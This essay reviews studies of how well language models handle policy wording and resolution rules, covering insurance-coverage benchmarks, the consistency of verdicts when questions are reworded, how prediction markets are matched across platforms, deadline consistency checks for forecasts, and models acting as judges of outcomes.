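The best evidence on current models comes from Coverage Cat, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. It calls itself an "AI-native insurance broker" on its product launch page, Product Hunt's *Coverage Cat* (2025). Coverage Cat's *How well does AI handle insurance tasks?* (2026) tests 12 models on 240 fictional tasks, which are grouped into 48 families of five and built from eight templates.

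The main chart covers only 48 of the tasks, one from each family. In these, the model had to find out facts about a customer, compare offers and submit an application only if the customer had agreed.

| Model | Tasks passed out of 48 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 4 Argon, Grok 4.7 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42 |
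| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 |

These scores mostly measure how well a model completes a purchase, although some tasks depend on small print. In eight of them, the model had to reject a cheaper offer because the household did not qualify for it.

The low scores are also a poor measure of how well the models handle insurance questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right values in all 48 tasks and failed 15 only because it put them in an invalid format. When Coverage Cat specified the format more clearly and ran each task twice, Sonnet 5.5 passed 95 of 96 attempts, up from 64 with the original format. Kimi K3 passed 64, up from 36, and the service that ran it caused 12 of its remaining failures.

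Other tasks directly tested how well models read policy documents. Each answer had to quote exactly from the clauses that applied. One set of these tasks changed a date, so this benchmark is the closest of the three to a minimal-pair test.

Coverage Cat gives the results for these tasks as differences between averages, but the scores can be calculated. The nine models in the original study passed 375 of their 432 purchase tasks, or 86.8%. Their success rate was 8.10 points higher on the basic reading tasks, at 94.9% (410 passes). On the changed-date tasks, it was 0.93 points lower than on the basic ones, at 94.0% (406 passes).

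If each changed-date task is paired with the basic task from its family, the limits given earlier for paired scores imply that the nine models together got both tasks right in somewhere between 88.9% and 94.0% of pairs. GPT-6 Astra probably did better than this average, because it passed all 40 tasks in a subset of eight complete families three times in a row.

These high scores suggest that the best current models rarely miss a changed date in a short fictional policy. But a new date does not always change the right answer, so some pairs may test only a harmless difference. AI also wrote the tasks and the answer keys, and no independent insurance expert has reviewed them. There are only eight templates, so a model that can handle those eight kinds of rule could pass every task.

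### The same dispute in nine question forms

A model should also reach the same verdict on a claim when someone words the question differently. This consistency became important to courts in 2024, when the American judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The case concerned a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline and whose insurance covered landscaping.

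Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested the reliability of language models' answers to coverage questions with 138 short insurance disputes. Each dispute pairs a definition from a policy with a loss that may or may not fit it. In one, a car policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's GPS device.

The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways and read the verdict from the first word of the answer. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and included Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. All are now old, and none reasoned before answering.

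A model's majority verdict on a dispute is the one it gave for most of the nine forms. The table shows how often each form produced the opposite verdict, across all models and disputes.

| Question about a policyholder called John | Answer that means "covered" | Verdicts against the model's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
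| Is he *not* covered? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is *not* covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | No | 61% |
| Do you disagree that he is *not* covered? | Yes | 44% |
| Option A is "covered", option B "not covered" | A | 39% |
| Option A is "not covered", option B "covered" | B | 24% |

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine forms. Changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is *not* covered" shifted the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 points for the basic version of Llama 70B and by 46 points for the version trained to follow instructions.

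Purushothama and colleagues treat these shifts as instability under superficial rewording, but some of the rewordings change the right answer. Adding "not" to a question, for example, changes it from "yes" to "no". A model that misses the "not" answers "yes" both times, so it seems to have reversed its interpretation of the policy. Much of the instability may therefore come from models failing to respond to a change that matters.

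A model that always answers "yes" also switches between "covered" and "not covered" when the form of the question changes, regardless of the policy's terms. Three of the models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

Changing the order of the options is a cleaner test of harmless changes because it involves no negation. Answers to the plain question went against the majority only slightly more often with "no or yes" than with "yes or no". The gap was larger with lettered options (39% versus 24%), even though the two versions contain the same information.

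GPT-4 was the most consistent model. It gave the same verdict on all nine forms of the question in only 5 disputes, but in another 63 only one form differed. About 18% of its verdicts differed from its own majority verdict in the same dispute, compared with 32% for all the models together. That is still too high for a court, because a party could keep rewording the question until the model gave the answer the party wanted.

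### Agreement with human readers

The disputes came from an earlier experiment that asked more than 1,300 American English speakers whether the policy covered the loss. About 30 people judged each dispute, answering "yes", "no" or "can't decide". In 84 of the 138 disputes, most people thought the policy covered the loss.

Purushothama and colleagues compared the share of people who answered "covered" with the probabilities each model gave the two verdicts. They measured the match with R², which is 1 if a straight line through the results predicts people's answers perfectly and 0 if it does not help. With the question form that suited each model best, GPT-4 reached 0.60 and the instruction-trained Llama 70B reached 0.52. No other model exceeded 0.27.

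At its best, GPT-4 predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of the disputes. That figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the probability at which a GPT-4 answer counted as "covered". Always predicting "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

Many of the disputes depend on vague words and have no settled answer, so disagreeing with most people is not necessarily a mistake. But GPT-4 may have missed a decisive detail in one of them. An artist fills a bathtub with paint to dip sculptures in, and the tub cracks and leaks through the floor. The policy covers damage from a sudden flow of *water* from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, while GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

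GPT-4's answer would fit an ordinary leaking bath, so this could be a familiar-answer error. The question may also have misled GPT-4, because it asked how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house is one. The people who rejected the claim had probably noticed that the substance was paint rather than water.

This experiment does not show how well people read real policies. The participants saw a one- or two-sentence definition, but a policyholder has to find the relevant exclusion in a long document. A fair comparison would give people and models the same full policies.

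Newer models seem steadier. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider repeated the test on GPT-5 in 2026 with similar disputes and new human answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its verdicts still did not match people's well. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* reworded legal questions in the language of ordinary and distressed users. The effect on three frontier models varied by model and area of law, and was sometimes almost zero.

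## Forecasting questions with different resolution rules

A forecasting question has a title that names an event and *resolution rules* that set the source, deadline and exceptions for deciding whether the event counts as having happened. Two questions with the same title can therefore have different correct answers, and a model that reads only the title may forecast the wrong event.

The rules matter most on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens as the rules define it and nothing otherwise, and a "no" contract does the reverse. If a "yes" contract costs 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 30%.

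### Source, deadline and exceptions

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030. Under its rules, SpaceX must confirm the landing, and a space agency such as NASA settles any dispute. The deadline is 31 December 2030. The travellers must also be alive on landing and leave the ship at least once.

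The deadline in the title is "before 2030", but the rules run to the end of 2030, so a landing in June 2030 would count only under the rules. A model that answered from the title would leave out twelve months in which the event could happen.

Resolution rules can fail if they lack exceptions for unusual endings such as ties and cancellations. The organizers of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the prediction market Polymarket could mark only one outcome as true, as Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues note in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025).

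Two questions with the same title, date and threshold can resolve differently if they use different data sources. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes two markets on the day's highest temperature in New York. Kalshi, a US exchange, uses readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses readings from LaGuardia Airport, where the recorded temperature is often different.

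Suppose both platforms ask whether the temperature will reach 40°F. "Yes" costs 45 cents on Kalshi and "no" costs 50 cents on Polymarket. A trader who thinks the contracts are identical buys both for 95 cents, expecting to receive exactly $1 whatever the weather. The table shows what happens with four invented pairs of readings.

| Central Park | LaGuardia | Kalshi outcome | Polymarket outcome | Trader receives |
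|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38°F | 39°F | No | No | $1 |
| 41°F | 42°F | Yes | Yes | $1 |
| 39°F | 41°F | No | Yes | $0 |
| 41°F | 39°F | Yes | No | $2 |

The station matters only when the readings fall on opposite sides of 40°F. Suppose that on 10 days in 100 only LaGuardia reaches 40°F, and on 6 days only Central Park does. The chance of "yes" then differs between the markets by just 4 percentage points (10 minus 6), so a forecaster who ignored the station would be slightly off. But the markets have opposite outcomes on 16 days in 100 (10 plus 6), and a trader who treated the contracts as identical would be wrong on all of those days.

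### Matching questions across platforms

To compare prices across platforms, one must first find the questions that ask the same thing. Gebele and Matthes collected 102,275 events from ten platforms, up to August 2025, which makes about five billion possible pairs. Their method narrows these down in three steps:

1. A filter keeps pairs from different platforms that share a topic category and were open at overlapping times.
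2. A program turns each market's text, including any available rules, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Texts with similar content get similar numbers, and the program keeps the 20 closest candidates for each market.
3. A language model discards the clearly incompatible pairs, then compares the conditions for "yes" in the rest.

The language model labels two markets equivalent if the same outcomes lead to "yes" in both. It labels one market a subset of another if a "yes" in the first guarantees a "yes" in the second, but not vice versa. For example, "Trump receives at least 300 Electoral College votes" is a subset of "Trump wins the election".

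Text similarity works well for finding candidate pairs. More than 99.9% of the related pairs that the researchers verified were among the 20 closest matches. But similarity doesn't reliably show whether two markets are equivalent, because subset pairs were only slightly further apart than equivalent ones. Moving a deadline from June to December, for example, changes one word in a long description. Two titles can also look different but mean the same thing, as with "Which party will win the Senate?" and "Senate control after the 2024 election?"

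To check the program, one person labelled 1,000 pairs from the last step and agreed with it closely, with a kappa of 0.94 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). The same person also labelled 1,000 pairs from the whole pool of candidates and agreed with the program almost completely, but nearly all of those pairs were unrelated and therefore easy. Most of the remaining errors were missed matches, which the researchers attribute to out-of-date markets, very specific rules and unstated limits on a question's scope.

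Gebele and Matthes then compared the rules of the markets labelled equivalent and, where they could, the outcomes. They found one exception, the New York temperature markets, where both the program and the human checker had missed the difference between the stations. Kappa cannot reveal this kind of error, because it counts a shared mistake as agreement. Comparing outcomes reveals it only when the difference changes a payout.

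A difference in resolution rules can go unnoticed when both rules give the same result, as they did in the 2024 US presidential election. Polymarket's contract depended on major news networks calling the race for Trump, and Kalshi's depended on his inauguration. Both happened, so both platforms paid "yes". If Trump had won but died before taking office, the two contracts would have resolved differently.

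Gebele and Matthes treat Kalshi's contract as a subset of Polymarket's, and say that a trader who held "yes" on Polymarket and "no" on Kalshi was certain to receive at least $1. In a footnote, they concede that both contracts would have paid nothing if the networks had called the race for the other candidate and Trump had still taken office. This was very unlikely, but the price gap averaged only about 3 cents before election night, so a trader would have had to be nearly certain that it would not happen.

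The researchers also report a false-positive rate below 2%. The term usually means the share of *unrelated* pairs that a test wrongly accepts. In that sense, a low rate doesn't guarantee that most accepted matches are right, because unrelated pairs can far outnumber related ones. The second step could pass on as many as two million candidates, but the program found only about 13,000 related pairs. Most warnings about altered contracts can be false for the same reason when few contracts are altered. If the researchers instead mean that fewer than 2% of the accepted matches were wrong, the matches are reliable.

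### Market pairs on election day

Such a test can go very badly when true matches are rare, as it did in Saguillo and colleagues' search for related markets on Polymarket. They looked for pairs of markets linked closely enough that a trader could buy a combination of contracts certain to win. Suppose one market is on who will win a state and another is on the margin of victory. "The Republican wins" is true exactly when one of the Republican margins is true, so a trader can profit if the prices are inconsistent.

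The study used 305 political markets with an end date of 5 November 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small reasoning model, received the questions from two markets at a time and listed every combination of outcomes that could occur together. If some combinations were impossible, the markets counted as dependent.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 46,360 |
| No usable answer | 4,727 |
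| Called independent | 40,057 |
| Called dependent | 1,576 |
| Dependent pairs that an automatic check kept | 374 |
| Dependent pairs that a manual check kept | 13 |

The manual check removed 361 of the 374 pairs, or 97%. These totals are consistent, but the breakdown by type of market is not, because it lists only 4 pairs of multiple-outcome markets entering the manual check and 11 passing it. Some of the labels must be wrong, although this would not change the main result.

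Nearly every pair that the model and the automatic check together accepted was wrong, even though their false-positive rate was low. They accepted fewer than 1% of the roughly 41,600 pairs that did not qualify.

In many of the rejected pairs, the model overstated a real link between the markets. For example, winning a swing state makes a candidate more likely to win the election but does not guarantee it. In other pairs, the model missed a decisive difference of a word or two, confusing the popular vote with the electoral vote, or the Senate with the House. The errors were concentrated, with eight ambiguous markets involved in 1,469 invalid pairs.

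The researchers gave the model the questions without the full rules, so some of the distinctions may not have been visible to it. The model also made logical errors. In an earlier trial, the researchers gave it single markets in which exactly one outcome had to be true. It listed the possible results correctly for 101 of 128 markets, and did worst when there were many outcomes.

### Relations between Kalshi markets

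A stronger model can use the rules to tell closely related contracts apart. In *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*, Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2027) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the questions and main rules of Kalshi markets, in batches of up to ten on the same topic, and asked which markets were related and why. It proposed 5,667 relations across eight monthly lists, from February to September 2026.

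Three of the contracts cover whether Donald Trump will be impeached, whether he will be impeached and removed, and whether he will leave office early. The model's ratings of two links between them fit the rules. It rated the link between removal and early departure as strong, noting that removal guarantees an early departure because both contracts have the same deadline of 20 January 2029. It rated the link between impeachment and removal as medium, because removal also requires the Senate to convict.

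The researchers tested the relations against price changes rather than having people check them. They expected the prices of related contracts to move together more than those of other contracts on the same topic, or in opposite directions if the model had predicted that. With the first week of each month excluded, the correlation between three-hour price changes was 0.071 higher for the proposed pairs. Only 301 of the 5,667 relations had enough trading for this comparison. Over full months, the difference was 0.026, which could be due to chance.

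Price movements can suggest that two contracts are related, but they are a poor test of whether a model has read the rules correctly. Temperatures in Central Park and at LaGuardia rise and fall together, so the prices of contracts on them would probably be highly correlated. The contracts would look like an excellent match even though they can have opposite outcomes.

### Earlier and later deadlines

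If two questions differ only in their deadlines, the event is at least as likely under the later deadline, because anything that happens by 30 June has also happened by 31 December.

How much the extra time adds depends on the event. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's chief executive will resign within a year, and resignation is equally likely at any time. The chance of no resignation is then 80% over the year and the same in each half. That half-year chance, multiplied by itself, must give 0.8, so the chance of a resignation within six months is

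$$1-\sqrt{0.8}\approx 0.106,$$

or 10.6%. It is slightly more than half of 20% because a resignation in the first half leaves nothing to happen in the second. Many events do not have a constant rate. If the executive's contract runs out in November, most of the 20% may belong to the last two months, and a forecast for June should be much lower.

Paleka and colleagues built a test that covers questions about the same event with two different deadlines. They asked models pairs of questions in which a "yes" to the first guarantees a "yes" to the second, and checked whether the first forecast was no higher than the second. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that an event happens by June and a 20% chance that it happens by December. A trader who could bet at those prices would buy "no" for June at 70 cents and "yes" for December at 20 cents. The two bets would cost 90 cents and pay at least $1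 whatever happened.

- If the event happens by June, the December contract pays $1.
- If it happens between July and December, both contracts pay, for a total of $2.
- If it does not happen by December, the June contract pays $1.

The trader makes at least 10 cents whatever happens. The researchers score an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee, but with prices that adjust as the trader bets. They derive a formula for two wordings of the same question, and it also holds for two deadlines when the earlier one has the higher forecast. With *a* for the June forecast and *b* for the December forecast, the score is

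$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{ab}+\sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}\right).$$

A pair of forecasts fails if it scores 0.01 or more. Forecasts of 30% and 20% score 0.013 and fail. Forecasts of 28% and 20% can't both be right either, but they score 0.009 and pass. The researchers allow this margin because a model's forecasts vary a little from one attempt to the next. The reported failure rates therefore leave out the smaller reversals.

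The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed three of the ten checks. Some of the questions came from forecasting sites, and a language model wrote the others from news articles.

| Pair of questions | Failures, forecasting sites | Failures, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the same question | 56% | 53% |
| A question and its opposite | 58% | 52% |
| A question whose "yes" guarantees the other's | 27% | 18% |

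The last row has the best results, but its check is easier to pass. Two wordings of a question fail if their forecasts are far apart in either direction, while a pair in the last row fails only if its forecasts are in the wrong order. If o1-mini had treated the two questions in each pair in that row as equally likely, with the same random variation as for two wordings, about half of the large gaps would have been in the wrong direction, giving failure rates of about 28% and 26%.

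The actual rate for the forecasting sites was 27%, so there is little sign that o1-mini correctly gave the broader question a higher probability. It did better on the news questions. This comparison is rough because the pairs include implications other than deadlines, and the two questions in some pairs may have had nearly equal probabilities.

The check also has a serious gap, because a model that ignored the deadline completely and gave 20% for both June and December would pass. To catch that error, a test needs pairs where the second forecast should be higher by a known amount. This gap may be one reason why passing the check is a poor guide to accuracy. Across the models, the correlation between results on the check and the usual measure of forecasting error was 0.51 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.21 on questions from news articles.

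Some later evidence suggests that models give deadlines too little weight. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, forecast 1,499 questions that ran until late 2025. The models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the events happened.

The researchers also noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions about whether it would act within the next three months almost always resolved to "no". A model would give forecasts that were too high on these questions if it correctly expected the plan to go ahead but underestimated how long it would take. A general bias towards "yes" would have the same effect, and the averages cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

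### Forecasts made without the rules

A model that isn't given the resolution rules has to guess what the question means, and new information can change its guess. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions. The models first received only the question and its date. In a second round, they also received up to ten news excerpts.

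One question was "Will MATS applications open in March?" Without news, a model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications in March, and gave "yes" a 58% chance. That was right. The news excerpts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. Given these excerpts, the model decided the question was about the show, where exhibitors apply months earlier, and lowered the chance to 35%.

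Karkar and Chopra call this error *definition drift*. It resembles a familiar-answer error, except that the best-known meaning came from search results instead of the model's memory. The model detected the ambiguity and included a caveat that the user might mean a different MATS, but it raised its forecast only from 30% to 35% to allow for this. Rules that named the programme would probably have prevented the error. The researchers do not report how often it occurred.

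Their other examples also leave rules unstated. One question was whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. The model's forecast was 12%, with the caveat that it should be higher if duties on particular products counted, since those sometimes exceed 150%. The researchers write that news then caused the model to answer "yes" incorrectly, but the output they print is "no" both times, so this case is weak evidence for the error they describe.

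One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be "above 6050 on June 13". It is a rare case in which the model estimated the chance under two resolution rules. When given news, the model assumed that the question meant the closing level and put the chance at about 55%. It estimated 60% to 65% if the highest level during the day counted. The second estimate should be higher, because an index that closes above 6050 must also have been above it during the day, but the size of the gap is only the model's guess.

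Changing only a question's resolution rules while keeping its title fixed would measure this effect directly, but neither Karkar and Chopra nor Paleka and colleagues did this. Temperature markets would suit such a test because old weather records show how often each station reaches a given threshold, so the tester would know roughly how far apart the forecasts for two stations should be. The test would also need a change that shouldn't affect the forecast, such as a new description of the same station.

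### Tournament bots that receive the fine print

Forecasting tournaments come closer to this ideal, at least in what they show the models. The forecasting site Metaculus ran one for bots in early 2026, with 297 scored questions. Metaculus gave its own bots each question along with its background, resolution criteria, fine print and a summary of the news. Before giving a probability, the bots had to describe one scenario that would lead to "yes" and one that would lead to "no", which should make their reasoning cover what counts as each answer. According to its maker, the winning bot, GreeneiBot2, also takes screenshots of the sources linked in a question and has a model read them.

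On 99 of the questions, a team of the best bots competed with ten professional forecasters. The bot team scored an average of 1.25 points below the professionals, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

This near-tie suggests that misreading the rules no longer lowers the best bots' team score much. It is weaker evidence about any single bot, because the team's forecast on yes-or-no questions was the median of its members' forecasts, and one bot could misread a deadline without changing the median much. Nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot, but Metaculus doesn't sort the errors by cause, so it is unclear how much of that gap came from misread rules.

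### Models as judges of outcomes

After a question's deadline, somebody has to reread the rules and decide what happened. Bosse and colleagues gave this job to three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, which could search the web. The agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions (8.7%). Claude Opus 4.5 then decided those questions. Where two of the three agents had agreed, it sided with them 74% of the time.

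These questions were unusually clear. The researchers started with 14,073 and kept only those that passed strict checks by other agents, including a check for ambiguity. Judges might disagree more often about ordinary questions.

Agreement does not guarantee a correct verdict either. An expert spent about 13 minutes checking each of 100 randomly sampled questions and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and the other two were questions the judges should have annulled because the resolution rules could not settle them. The researchers estimate an overall error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

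The missed annulments point to a problem with sources. The expert thought 3 of the 100 questions needed annulling, each because the required data were not available. At that rate, about 45 of the 1,499 questions would need annulling, but the judges annulled only five, and all five annulments came from Claude. The Gemini agents tended to accept excerpts from search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

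Deadlines also caused problems. One question asked whether the US transport department would list certain road-safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The judges read the page in January 2026, by which time it could have changed. Gemini found a "last updated" date within the period and gave a verdict without checking further. Claude, depending on its prompt, either found archived copies of the page from the right dates or concluded that it could not verify the answer.

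A careful forecaster can score badly if the judge records the wrong outcome. The usual measure of error, the *Brier score*, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A model that gives a 90% probability to an event that happens has an error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the judge wrongly records "no", the error becomes 0.9² = 0.81.

Shared mistakes could also favour some models. Gemini 3 Pro was both the main judge and the best forecaster in this experiment, with an average error of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. If it misread a rule in the same way in both roles, the mistake would improve its score. This is unlikely to explain its whole lead. Recording the wrong outcome changes the gap between two models' errors on that question by twice the difference between their forecasts. If 2% of the outcomes were wrong, the two models' forecasts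 on those questions would have to differ by about 38 percentage points on average, always in Gemini's favour, to produce its 0.015 lead.

The rules can also change after a market opens. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs the settlement records of 185,550 Polymarket questions. Participants formally disputed about 1% of proposed outcomes. Market creators also added 1,549 clarifications after their markets opened, most of them before anyone had proposed an outcome. That is fewer than one per hundred questions, but a model that relied on a saved copy of the original text of such a market would have incomplete rules.
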